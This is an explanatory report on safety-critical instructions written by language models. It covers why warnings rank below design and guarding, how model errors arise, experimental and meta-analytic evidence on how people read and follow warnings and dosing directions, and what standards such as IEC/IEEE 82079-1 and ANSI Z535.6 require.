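# Safety-critical instructions written by language models, and the standards they should meet

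## What counts as a safety-critical instruction, and how a language model writes one

A safety-critical instruction is a text that tells someone how to do something and can cause serious injury or death if it contains an error or leaves something out. Examples include the dosing directions on a bottle of children's medicine and the steps a mechanic follows to cut the power to a press before reaching into it. Until recently, people wrote all such texts. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce new text on request, now draft some of them, and chatbots built on these models give similar instructions to anyone who asks.

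### Instructions, warnings and safety documents

Most safety-critical instructions contain warnings, which name a hazard, its consequence and how to avoid it. The manual for a turkey fryer, a large pot of oil on a propane burner, typically warns that hot oil can cause severe burns, so children and pets should be kept away. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) adds a fourth component, a signal word such as DANGER or CAUTION that catches the eye. The review recommends explicit wording. "Severe lung injury can result" gives the user of a chemical more reason to act than "You could be injured", and the label should name the type of protective equipment to wear. The review also recommends keeping warnings short, since few people will finish a long description of a hazard. A writer therefore has to leave some information out,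 and omitting the wrong information can be dangerous.

A safety document is a text that professionals use to find, record or argue about hazards. The fryer's manufacturer might keep a hazard analysis, which is a systematic list of what can go wrong, how bad it would be, and what prevents it. One line would cover the risk that a dog knocks the stand over and causes severe burns, with a wider base as the prevention. The cook never sees this list, but if that line is missing, the designer may not widen the base and whoever writes the manual may not mention tipping.

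### Why warnings come last

Safety engineers deal with a hazard in a fixed order of preference, which *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) summarises as design, guard, warn. A hair spray maker who replaces a flammable propellant with a nonflammable one removes the hazard by design. A punch press that runs only while the operator holds down a switch with each hand still has a dangerous piston, but this guard keeps the operator's fingers out from under it. A warning leaves the hazard in place and relies on the person at risk, who may not see the warning, may not understand it, or may understand it and carry on regardless.

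The front seats of most cars sold in the United States recline almost flat, and in that position the shoulder belt no longer touches the passenger's chest and stops working properly. Nearly every manufacturer addresses this with a warning in the owner's manual. Laughery and Wogalter cite studies in which most people did not know of the hazard but understood it as soon as someone pointed it out. A seat that could not recline that far, or an interlock that kept it upright while the engine ran, would not depend on anyone reading the manual.

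The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to follow the same order. They must eliminate hazards or minimise the risks, then take protective measures, then inform users of the remaining risks. For workplaces, *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, ranks five levels of control. The top three (elimination, substitution and engineering controls) work better because they depend little on what the worker does. Work practices and training, which include most written procedures, come fourth, ahead only of protective equipment.

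Warnings are still necessary. Laughery and Wogalter point out that a fenced power station still needs a sign on the fence. But because warnings rank below design and guarding, an instruction deals with the hazards those measures leave, and if it is wrong, there may be no other protection. A model that drafts warnings in seconds also makes the least reliable measure the quickest to produce, which may tempt a manufacturer in a hurry to rely on warnings alone.

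### Three routes to the reader

Every route by which a model's words reach someone who acts on them involves a developer and a deployer. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to write for, or talk to, its own readers. The routes differ in who comes between the model and the reader, which affects who is liable.

**The published route.** A manufacturer or employer drafts a text with a model and issues it under its own name to customers or workers. A qualified reviewer may or may not check the draft before use. The law blog Product Law Perspective describes AI that generates step-by-step instructions, translates them and drafts warnings to ANSI Z535.6, the US standard for safety information in manuals, and advises that a human always review the result. Employers may often skip that review. In a survey by Tradesafe, a safety vendor,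 only 23% of safety professionals said that AI-generated safety documents get an independent review, and 36% of workers had come across such documents with outdated, vague, incorrect or missing content, according to EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026). A vendor's survey is weak evidence for exact percentages, but WorkSafeNB, which oversees workplace safety in New Brunswick, has found similar kinds of error. Some AI-drafted policies it saw cited the laws of other provinces or US standards, and others left out the hazards of the actual workplace, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026).

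A small Michigan drug maker went further, using AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and production records, its owner told inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The inspectors found that the firm had sold drugs without process validation, the legally required evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes the intended product. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required". The firm has since stopped production. If it starts again, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces.

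In the **signed route**, a doctor, pharmacist or safety engineer drafts the text with a model, checks it and signs it. The professional is the reviewer, the hospital or firm is usually the deployer, and the reader is a patient or worker who sees a human name at the bottom. The signature is only as reliable as the professional's check. Ontario's auditor general found that nine of 20 AI transcription systems evaluated for doctors had fabricated clinical information, including referrals and test orders that never happened (also reported by Canadian HR Reporter). Those systems write clinical notes rather than instructions, but a doctor who signs without reading would pass on an invented dose as easily as an invented test order.

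In the **direct route**, a chatbot answers the user and nobody checks the answer first. The developer is often also the deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed 3.4 million conversations from a panel of US volunteers, found that one in ten was mainly about health. The share peaks at about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning, when few clinics are open. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*), but this doesn't show whether the information is accurate. A farmer in Chuzhou, China, destroyed 24.7 acres of sesame seedlings after following a chatbot's incorrect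 advice on weedkiller without verifying it, according to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*.

### How a model produces the text

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given the request and everything it has written so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer first fits the model to a huge body of text (pretraining) and then adjusts it towards answers that people or automated tests score highly (post-training).

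Neither stage guarantees true statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to some errors even if every sentence in the training text is correct. They turn the model into a classifier that sorts valid statements from errors in an equal mix of the two, and show that

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

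Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements among the plausible ones, and δ is a calibration term that is normally small after pretraining. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the classifier does badly and there are hundreds of wrong answers for each right one, so the bound implies a substantial error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The minimum interval between doses of a rarely used drug and the valve that isolates a particular boiler also seem to be facts with little pattern to learn, unlike rules of grammar.

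Post-training could teach a model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so a guess always has the better expected score. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work showing that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that their stated confidence roughly tracks how often they are right. A deployer could use these confidence levels to mark doubtful passages for a reviewer. A medicine label cannot say "probably", so any doubt about its text has to be resolved before the label is issued.

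A deployer can put the approved leaflet, the hazard analysis or the patient's record into the request, or have software search for relevant passages and add them. The model can then restate a figure from the source instead of reproducing one from training. People who ask a chatbot directly can supply documents too. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for users to share their medical records, as described in CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*. Sources also give a reviewer something to compare the draft with, but they do not rule out mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1, even though the word was in the question. A model also cannot restate information that nobody supplied, so a generic lockout procedure can omit a second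 power supply that only the site's electrician knows about.

Fluent wording doesn't help readers spot these errors. Careful prose from a person is at least weak evidence of careful checking, but a model writes "5 mL every six hours" and "15 mL every four hours" with equal polish. The safety office at Michigan Tech describes the most dangerous drafts as 80% correct and written with complete confidence, but missing critical operational controls. It says that understaffed teams rely too heavily on grammar and layout when they review such drafts. The 80% figure is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but the Michigan drug maker's case fits the same pattern.

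### How an instruction fails

A hypothetical syrup contains 120 mg of drug in every 5 mL. The dose is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a 12 kg child needs 120 mg, which is 5 mL, or one teaspoon. Doses must be at least six hours apart. The label can fail because its text is wrong, because the reader misunderstands it, or because the reader doesn't follow it.

| Failure | On the syrup label | Question |
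|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "One tablespoon" (15 mL) | Is it right? |
| Omission | No minimum interval between doses | Is it right? |
| Invention | "Safe with other fever medicines", which no source supports | Is it right? |
| Wrong order | "Give the dose, then check whether the child has already had one" | Is it right? |
| Too general for the case | "Children: 5 mL", which is double the dose for a baby of 6 kg | Is it right? |
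| Correct but misread | The parent reads "teaspoon" and takes a large kitchen spoon | Is it understood? |
| Correct but ignored | The fever returns after three hours and the parent gives more | Is it followed? |

The categories overlap a little, because a wrong value is also a statement that the source does not support. But a reviewer can catch a wrong value by comparing figures, which isn't possible with an added reassurance that contains no figure.

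Changing one word to "tablespoon" triples the dose to 360 mg, so four doses in a day give the child 1,440 mg instead of 480 mg. Leaving out the interval can do the same harm even with the correct spoon. A parent who repeats 5 mL every two hours gives twelve doses in a day, which is also 1,440 mg. The omission is probably harder to catch. A reviewer can see the word "tablespoon" and question it, but will notice the missing interval only if they know it should be there or check the label against a list of required items.

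Misreading is an old problem. *Measures and Their Equivalents*, a note from 1876, reports the death of a child whose opium medicine had directions in "teaspoonful" doses. The family's teaspoon held three times the intended amount. In 2015 the American Academy of Pediatrics endorsed the millilitre as the only unit for children's liquid medicines and preferred oral syringes for measuring them, according to Healio's *Dosing errors persist in liquid medication for children* (2016). With a syringe, the correct dose depends less on the wording and more on the device, which is a step up the order of hazard control.

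The three questions need different kinds of evidence. Experts can judge whether a text is right by checking it against its sources and the hazards of the task, provided they resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Finding out whether readers understand the text requires a user test, in which typical readers must find, explain or carry out what it says. Some standards set a pass mark for this test. Only readers' behaviour shows whether they follow the text. Wogalter and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which a message must pass through the stages of attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation before it affects behaviour.

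A good result on one question can make a bad result on another worse. A model may rewrite a dense leaflet in plain sentences that every parent understands but leave out the six-hour interval between doses. And if the dose on a label is wrong, a parent is more likely to give that dose if the label states it clearly.

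## Experiments on how people read and follow warnings and doses

For about four decades, psychologists have run experiments on whether people understand and follow warnings and directions. Nearly all of this work used texts written by people, but texts from language models have to work for the same readers. Many researchers organise their results with the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues proposed in 1999. In this model, a source, such as a drill manufacturer, sends a warning through a channel, such as a label, a manual or a recorded voice. The warning must then pass through the stages of attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation before it changes behaviour. *Warning Research: An Integrative Perspective* condenses the same process to four steps: notice, encode, comprehend and comply.

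An experiment with a filing cabinet found that far fewer people followed a warning than noticed it. Paul Frantz and colleagues asked 84 people to set up an office, supposedly so that researchers could study how people arrange furniture. A label across the front of the cabinet directed users to load the bottom drawer first, and neither drawer could be opened until someone removed it. *Safety Signs & Labels* (Young, Frantz and colleagues, 2002), a review by four staff of a safety consultancy, reports that 82 of the 84 people noticed the label and 57% read at least part of it, but only 14 loaded the bottom drawer first. Ten of those 14 hadn't read any of the label, so at most four of the 84 people loaded the cabinet safely because of the warning.

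### Source and channel

Readers judge a warning partly by who issued it. Wogalter and colleagues cite research in which the named source changed how hazardous people thought a product was and how much they believed the warning. Andrews (2011), in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter in an FDA guide, reports that the words "Government Warning" helped people find the warning on alcohol labels faster. But frequent drinkers found the alcohol warnings less believable than other people did.

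Most users may not read a safety instruction in a manual, however well it is worded. In a survey of 365 people, 59% said they had read the owner's manual of the car they drove most, and those people said they had read about 53% of it. If the others read none, the average driver had read less than a third of the manual, by their own account. When 84 students installed a disk drive, those with more experience of computers and similar equipment were less likely to follow the safety instructions, especially if only the manual contained them.

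Smith (2010), in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, tested the manual and the label together. In the experiment, 187 students had either 15 seconds or five minutes with a computer manual, spent ten minutes on a distracting shopping task, and were then asked to install a memory chip without the manual. The manual's warning listed three steps: unplug the power cord, flip out a support foot, and put on a wrist tether that discharges static electricity. Some students found the same warning on the machine, in the format of the US standard, ANSI Z535. Others found an illegibly blurred copy of that label, a vague label reading "Incorrect installation can damage your computer", or no label. The table shows how many of the three steps each group performed on average.

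| Label on the machine | 15 seconds with manual | 5 minutes with manual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Vague | 0.39 | 1.22 |
| Blurred | 0.56 | 1.85 |
| Full | 1.29 | 2.39 |

More time with the manual helped, as did the full label, and the two benefits were roughly additive. The vague label did no better than no label. Repeating an explicit warning on the product therefore helps even people who have read the manual, but a general caution may have no effect.

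The results for individual steps are less encouraging than the totals. The students had to unplug the cord to open the machine, and the open cover rested on the support foot, so the task itself required both steps. Only the tether was purely a precaution. With five minutes of reading and the full label, 96% unplugged the cord but only 52% wore the tether. With 15 seconds of reading and no label, about 6% wore it.

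### Attention and comprehension

Wogalter and colleagues list the features that make a warning easier to notice, including large bold print, strong contrast, colour, borders and symbols. Labels that the user has to handle are even easier to notice. People found warnings on bottles fastest when they were printed horizontally on the front. These findings are useful to designers, but most come from studies in which people were looking for a warning or researchers had shown them one.

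People absorbed in a task may not look at a warning sign. In an experiment by Smith-Jackson and Durak, 37 people mixed harmless powders and liquids that the researchers had made to seem dangerous. A sign directly above the bench called for gloves and goggles, which lay on the table. Nobody looked at the sign before starting. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to wear the equipment, people who had worked under a colourful ANSI-style sign averaged 87.6 out of 100, against 69.1 for those under a plain one. From those ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that the colourful sign worked.

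Young and colleagues reviewed the few studies that compared how people behaved with ANSI-style warnings and with plainer ones, and found no reliable advantage for the ANSI style. This seems to conflict with Smith's result, but Smith's full label was also the only legible one that said what to do. The blurred label, which had the standard's layout and colours without its content, did only slightly better than no label, so most of the benefit probably came from the explicit words. This is a reason to be wary of a model's draft that has every heading and signal word but no specific precaution.

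Layout helps people who are already reading a warning. In a study of warnings about toxic shock syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness linked to tampons and diaphragms, readers found information faster in a bulleted list of symptoms than in a paragraph. Signal words help less than their precise definitions suggest. People consistently rank DANGER as the most serious and NOTICE as the least, but often see no clear difference between WARNING and CAUTION.

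People can also understand a hazard without knowing what to do about it. *Hazard Communication* (Sattler, Lippy and Jordan, 1997), a review for the US workplace safety agency OSHA, notes that people generally understood Canada's flame and poison symbols but had difficulty working out which precautions a particular product needed. The review also found that explaining a symbol once can greatly improve comprehension. Manufacturers selling to the public usually can't provide that explanation the way an employer can in training.

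### Familiarity with the product

People are less likely to read the warning on a product they know well, such as a chainsaw they have used for years. Conzola collects the evidence in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, much of it in the form of correlations, which range from −1 to 1. When students rated 72 products, the correlation between familiarity with a product and willingness to read its warning was −0.64. When visitors to a flea market rated 12 products, it was −0.66.

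The effect of familiarity also seems to depend on the product. In a study by Godfrey and colleagues, people were less likely to look for warnings on familiar products that were only slightly hazardous, such as dishwashing detergent (r = −0.50), but there was no significant link for pesticides and turpentine. In the 72-product study, the link between familiarity and reading became only marginally significant once the researchers allowed for how hazardous each product seemed. Familiarity therefore seems to discourage people from reading warnings mostly by making products look safe.

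Goldhaber and deTurck found a similar pattern with warning signs at swimming pools. They asked 24 pool owners to inspect a pool in a showroom as if they might buy it, and then asked about the NO DIVING sign beside it. Those who had owned a pool longest were more likely to have missed the sign or to be unsure whether there was one. In a second study, of 864 school students, those who had previously dived into the shallow end of their school's pool were less likely to notice the signs there.

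Conzola sets out three explanations. People may have concluded that the product is safe after using it many times without harm ("benign experience"). They may be following a routine without much conscious thought. Or they may have become habituated, responding less to a warning the more often they see it. Conzola's own experiments help a little in choosing between these explanations. Magazine advertisements made people feel that they knew a product better, but did not reliably make it seem safer and had no measurable effect on how much of the warning they remembered. Feeling familiar with a product may therefore do little harm unless people have actually used it without incident.

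Immediately after seeing a cigarette warning, smokers remembered more of it than non-smokers did, presumably because they had seen it so often. People who had been injured by a product, or knew someone who had, said they would take more care with it. But in an experiment with power tools, people who ignored the warnings were more likely to have been injured by a similar tool before.

### The cost of complying

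Familiarity can also make people less likely to follow a warning they have understood. Zeitlin asked 40 students to cut with an electric chainsaw and adjust it. All had used power tools, but only half had used a chainsaw. The experienced half followed fewer of the warnings, although they recognised the safety instructions just as well as the beginners did. Clearer wording probably wouldn't have changed what they did.

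Researchers have studied motivation mainly by varying how much trouble the safe action takes. In *Warning compliance* (McKenna, 1988), a thesis that Wogalter supervised, people performed a chemistry task whose instructions included a warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer people wore them when doing so took more effort. The presence of one other person who wore the equipment raised compliance, and the presence of one who didn't lowered it, whether the effort was large or small. *Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) repeated the result and found that a majority within a larger group had the same influence. A new worker may therefore ignore even a well-written procedure if the rest of the crew does.

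Hathaway and Dingus observed 420 players, without their knowledge, on racquetball courts, where a ball can cause serious eye injuries. Only 10% wore protective eyewear when a plain sign called for it, and the same share did when the sign was ANSI-style. The university already had signs nearby recommending eye protection, so the new ones may have added little. Eyewear use rose significantly when the researchers provided eyewear near the courts and when the sign stated the specific consequence of not wearing it.

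Ease probably also explains one of the better results for signs, since following them took only a few steps. Shaver and Braun put up scaffolding in front of three adjoining doors and watched 4,620 people. Signs that directed people to the centre door significantly increased the number who avoided the hazardous doors, and a plain black-and-white sign worked as well as a colourful one with a symbol. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) makes the same argument from learning theory, in which immediate and certain consequences change behaviour more than delayed and unlikely ones. For example, "Out of Order" signs work well because anyone who ignores them finds out at once.

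People also differ in how they respond to warnings. *Individual Differences in Behavioral Compliance to Warnings Representing Varying Degrees of Threat* used a simulated chemistry demonstration and found that the effect of the experimental condition depended on how much a person sought risk and sensation, and on how much attention they paid to their health. A writer can do little about these differences, but a manufacturer can make the safe action easier for everyone by putting gloves in the box with a chemical, which is closer to a design change than to a warning.

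### Where the warning stands among the steps

In his chemical-mixing experiments of the 1980s, Wogalter had people follow written steps to mix substances that looked hazardous, and recorded whether they wore the mask and gloves that a warning called for. The warning worked better before the steps than after them, probably because a person who follows instructions line by line may finish mixing before reaching a warning at the end.

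Frantz's experiments instead favoured placing each warning inside the instructions, next to the step it concerns, and Wogalter and colleagues call the evidence on this point equivocal. Benysh's *The effects of knowledge type and warning format on attention* could reconcile the findings. Beginners were more likely to retain warnings built into the instructions. People who already knew the procedure made fewer errors and worked faster when warnings stood out visually, and building the warnings in made no significant difference to them. The study had only 16 participants, so this is weak support, but it makes sense because a beginner reads every step, whereas an experienced user skims and needs something to catch the eye.

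The two positions are compatible in practice. Any mention of equipment the reader must wear from the start belongs at the top. A warning about a hazard that arises at step six belongs just before the action in that step.

### What the meta-analyses found

There are four main meta-analyses on warnings. Each pools the results of many experiments, because a single experiment with 40 students can easily mislead.

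The earliest of these reviews, *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997), covered 15 studies with 79 experimental conditions. It found that both students and non-students behaved more safely with a warning than without one. Compliance varied widely, and in a few studies warnings reduced safe behaviour.

*Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (Argo and Main, 2004) covered more than 44 studies and analysed each stage separately. People paid more attention to warnings that were vivid or placed on the product itself, and to warnings for products they knew less well. None of the features examined affected comprehension. According to Andrews's summary, the paper also found that people complied more when they knew the product better and when complying cost more. Both findings contradict most of the experiments above. Comparisons across studies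 can mislead in this way if, for example, costly precautions tend to accompany products that people already fear. The summary may also have the direction wrong. Experiments that varied cost directly are better evidence of its effect.

The largest of these meta-analyses, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), drew 243 effect sizes from 66 articles. It separated labels meant to make people cut down or stop, such as those on cigarettes and alcohol, from labels about using a product safely. The table gives the average correlation between the label and each outcome.

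| Outcome | Cut down or stop | Use safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

If two groups are the same size and half of all the people behave safely, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 70% of those with the label behave safely, compared with 30% of those without it. A correlation of 0.18 means 59% compared with 41%. It is probably easier to get someone to wear gloves for ten minutes than to give up smoking, and safety instructions belong mostly in the second column of the table, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

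The second column also raises a problem for the C-HIP model. If a warning worked only by passing through every stage, its effect should shrink along the way, as it broadly does for cigarettes and alcohol. But for safe use, the effect on behaviour is larger than the effect on judgment. Perhaps people follow a clear direction without changing their opinion of the danger, or the behaviour studies may have used stronger warnings and easier tasks than the judgment studies. We can't tell which from the averages, but a poor score for changing people's beliefs doesn't prove that an instruction will fail.

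In the analysis, the effect was larger (r = 0.49) when the label was part of a wider campaign that had already introduced its message. Employers can do something similar by teaching a procedure before posting it on the wall.

The most recent meta-analysis, *How Effective Are Warnings?* (Hancock and colleagues, 2020), covered 30 studies and 272 effect sizes. Its results favour warnings that are built into the task, clearly worded and close to the person at risk. This agrees with the experiments on placement and with Argo and Main's finding that people are more likely to notice a warning when it is on the product.

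All four analyses draw on overlapping sets of experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They still support a moderate average effect of warnings, which varies a lot with the task and the reader, and they give no support to the common view that nobody reads warnings.

### Reading and measuring a dose

Following a dosing direction takes more work than following a typical warning, because the reader has to turn a sentence into an amount and a schedule. Motivation matters less at first, since the reader usually wants to follow the direction.

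For *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels* (2006), Davis, Wolf and colleagues showed five pill-bottle labels to 395 English-speaking adults at primary care clinics in three US states. They asked each person how they would take the medicine, and 46% misunderstood at least one label. Among patients with low literacy, 71% could correctly state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 35% could count out the four tablets needed for a day. A pharmacist who asks such a patient to repeat the directions may hear the right words and wrongly conclude that the patient understands them. A test of an instruction should therefore have people do what it says, or at least show how they would do it.

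*Effect of Standardized, Patient-Centered Label Instructions* (Wolf and colleagues, 2011) compared two kinds of label wording among 500 adults. The ordinary wording left patients to do a small calculation and choose the times, while the explicit wording tied doses to parts of the day (morning, noon, evening, bedtime). Patients were about a third more likely to interpret the explicit wording correctly. Adding a graphic to it reduced correct interpretation slightly, to about 0.93 times the rate for the words alone. Symbols help people notice a warning, but they don't necessarily help people understand a schedule, and a designer would find this out only by testing the label with and without them.

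Inconsistent wording can also keep patients from combining doses. *Helping Patients Simplify and Safely Use Complex Prescription Regimens* (Wolf et al., 2011) reports another study, in which 464 adults planned when to take seven medicines. The medicines could be taken at four times a day, but people spread them over six on average. When one label said "twice daily" and another "every 12 hours", 79% did not consistently plan to take the two together. Each direction was correct, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would have passed both. Someone has to read all of a patient's directions together, whether a person or a model wrote them.

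*A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence* (Wolf and colleagues, 2016) compared explicit labels with standard ones in a trial of 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure who were taking their own medicines. After nine months, 86% of patients with explicit labels could demonstrate proper use, against 77% of those with standard labels. Overall, patients with explicit labels were no more likely to keep taking their medicine as prescribed, although those with limited literacy were.

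In *Liquid Medication Errors and Dosing Tools*, Yin and colleagues (2016) asked 2,110 parents to measure nine doses of liquid medicine each, using a cup and two kinds of syringe. They counted any amount more than 20% off as an error, and 84% of parents made at least one. At least once, 21% measured more than double the right dose. The odds of an error were 4.6 times as high with a cup as with a syringe. The units mattered much less. The odds were 1.2 times as high when the label used teaspoons and the tool showed both teaspoons and millilitres as when the label and tool used only millilitres.

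An earlier study by the same group, *Unit of Measurement Used and Parent Medication Dosing Errors* (Yin and colleagues, 2014), found a stronger link between the unit and dosing errors. It assessed 287 parents whose children had recently been prescribed a liquid medicine. Those who thought in teaspoons or tablespoons had about twice the odds of a dosing error compared with those who used only millilitres. These parents had chosen their own measuring tools, and the ones who used spoon units were more likely to use a kitchen spoon. In the 2016 experiment everyone had a proper tool, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results. Much of the harm from the word "teaspoon" comes from people measuring with kitchen spoons, which supports the paediatricians' preference for oral syringes.

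### How far the experiments apply outside the laboratory

The dosing studies measure what people can do at a clinic while a researcher waits for an answer. A parent at home with a feverish child would probably do worse. Sattler and colleagues found that stress significantly lowers compliance with warnings. They also complain that too much of the research uses college students instead of workers, and that researchers often ask people what they would do instead of watching them.

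Much of this is because researchers may not ethically expose volunteers to a real danger to see whether they heed the label. The substitutes are imperfect. Saying you would wear gloves takes no effort, and Visual Expert, a consultancy that writes on human error, argues that people's ratings of what they would do grossly overstate what they actually do when the precaution is burdensome. The behavior of the 37 people who mixed chemicals without looking at the sign supports this.

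Staging can also lower compliance, because participants may assume that the experimenter won't let them come to harm. Several of Smith's students doubted that the old computer worked, so they had little reason to protect it from static. A low compliance rate in the laboratory therefore doesn't always mean that people would be as careless at home.

Fewer studies observe people in ordinary life, and their results are mostly discouraging. Examples include the racquetball players and Ford's Escort cars of 1991 to 1994, which had an automatic shoulder belt and a separate lap belt that people had to fasten themselves. Labels on the sun visors told occupants to wear both, and over those years Ford changed the label until it closely resembled the ANSI style. Young and colleagues compared lap-belt use in crash records and found 58%, 60%, 65% and 58% for the four model years, with no reliable difference.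 True use was probably lower, since investigators often had to take people's word for it. Restyling the label made no visible difference, but the figures do not show whether the label was better than no label.

Experiments are therefore better for ranking two versions of an instruction than for predicting how many people will follow either. A manufacturer can reasonably use this evidence to choose an explicit warning over a vague one, but not to conclude that half its customers will wear the tether. Courts in some US states nevertheless presume that a user would have heeded an adequate warning.

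### Whether too many warnings dilute each other

Critics say that readers ignore all warnings when a writer includes one for every hazard, as a cautious writer may want to do if each warning helps a little. Occupational Health & Safety describes drivers who pass a "Slow, Work Zone" sign and miles of barrels without seeing any construction, and who learn that such signs mean little. People also assume that products have a large built-in margin of safety.

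One argument against long warnings is that they take up the reader's time. Andrews reports that people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones. Two experiments with filing cabinets are consistent with this. In the earlier one, which used a plainer label, 40% of people read the whole label and up to 53% complied. In the later one, nobody read the whole label and 17% complied. But the tasks also differed, so the length of the label may not explain the results.

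The other claim is that false or irrelevant warnings teach people not to respond. Thorley and colleagues posted a warning outside a classroom, and over a semester students paid less attention to it and complied with it less often. Research on alarms also finds that people respond slowly to an alarm that is usually false, which can be a sensible use of their time. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watched for nearby aircraft while performing a flying task. As the alerting system gave more false alerts, they complied with it less, but their flying improved. The researchers still judged that more false alerts could be justified, because a system that missed real conflicts was worse.

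Repetition isn't always harmful either. The 2017 meta-analysis found a small positive association (r = 0.12) between how often people were exposed to a label and how well it worked. When researchers rotated several warnings on alcohol labels, people learned more about the hazards than they did from a single fixed label. The dilution argument is much stronger when a relevant warning appears among twenty that don't apply than when people often see one relevant warning. Most of the support for the argument is indirect, though, and it wouldn't justify leaving out a hazard that can kill.

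The person responsible for a text therefore has to decide which cautions deserve the space, based partly on how severe each hazard is and whether the reader already knows about it. On the children's syrup from the previous section, the six-hour interval should be next to the dose, where a tired parent will see it. Advice to store the bottle away from sunlight can go in the leaflet.

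## What written standards require of instructions

Laws, regulations and technical standards specify much of what instructions must contain. Some also govern how an organisation produces the text, and a few require evidence that readers can use it. A technical standard is a set of requirements that a committee of experts has agreed on. Following one is usually voluntary, but it can become compulsory in practice if a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract.

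### The general standard for product instructions

IEC/IEEE 82079-1, *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019), covers printed and on-screen instructions for products ranging from a can of paint to an industrial plant. The standard, which three international standards bodies developed together, treats instructions as part of the product and sets requirements for the text, the process of producing it and evaluation.

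The text must be complete, correct, concise, consistent, comprehensible and accessible. It must also leave out what the audience doesn't need, a requirement called minimalism. This can conflict with completeness when a product has many minor hazards. Safety information has its own clauses, including one on quick-start guides, which may be all a buyer reads.

The process clauses cover planning, information sources, risk management, version control, review, testing and maintenance of the text after release. Tillmann (2023), a member of the international group that develops the standard, adds in the presentation *DIN EN IEC/IEEE 82079-1* that each piece of information should come from a single source, to reduce contradictions between documents.

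The standard also defines three levels of competence for the people who prepare instructions. At level 1, a writer has broad knowledge, can solve problems and takes responsibility for the work. Level 2 requires more extensive knowledge and the ability to supervise others. Level 3 adds project management and responsibility for processes that may not go as planned. A separate clause covers the competence of translators.

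An annex describes three ways to evaluate instructions, which are a check that nothing is missing, a desk check by an inspector, and an empirical check of whether the text works. The annex is guidance only, but the main part of the standard also describes empirical methods and has a clause on keeping evidence of the evaluation. The standard doesn't set one pass mark for all products, which would be hard because they range from paint to power stations.

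IEC/IEEE 82079-1 is voluntary and is meant mainly as a basis for standards on particular products. The British standards body BSI (2020) expected conformity with it to start appearing in commercial contracts and safety assessments, and noted that enforcement agencies might also use it.

### Safety messages and machine handbooks

In the United States, ANSI Z535.6 sets out how to present safety messages in manuals. Its signal words have fixed meanings. DANGER is for a hazard that will cause death or serious injury if the reader does not avoid it, WARNING for one that could, and CAUTION for one that could cause minor or moderate injury. NOTICE marks advice unrelated to injury, such as how to avoid damaging the product. A message should contain the usual parts of a warning, but the writer may omit any that are obvious from context.

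ANSI Z535.6 also sorts messages by where they appear. In the manual for a turkey fryer, "Read this manual before lighting the burner" on the cover is a supplemental directive. A safety chapter near the front contains grouped messages. A section message at the head of the chapter on draining the oil applies to the whole chapter. An embedded message is part of a step, such as "Lower the turkey slowly, so that the oil does not boil over", and does not need a signal word or coloured panel. A writer can put general precautions first and specific ones beside the action, which fits the experiments on placement reasonably well.

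Signal words have different meanings under different labeling systems. The US Federal Hazardous Substances Act, which governs household chemicals, requires DANGER on products that are extremely flammable, corrosive or highly toxic, and WARNING or CAUTION on other hazardous ones. A language model that has learned from labels written under different systems could easily choose a word that is wrong under the system that applies.

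ISO 20607, from 2019, covers the safety-related content, structure and presentation of a machine's instruction handbook, for every stage from transport to dismantling. It builds on ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, under which designers first reduce risks through the design itself, then add guards, and then warn users. The handbook therefore has to deal with the remaining (residual) risks, which neither a writer nor a model can know without the manufacturer's risk assessment.

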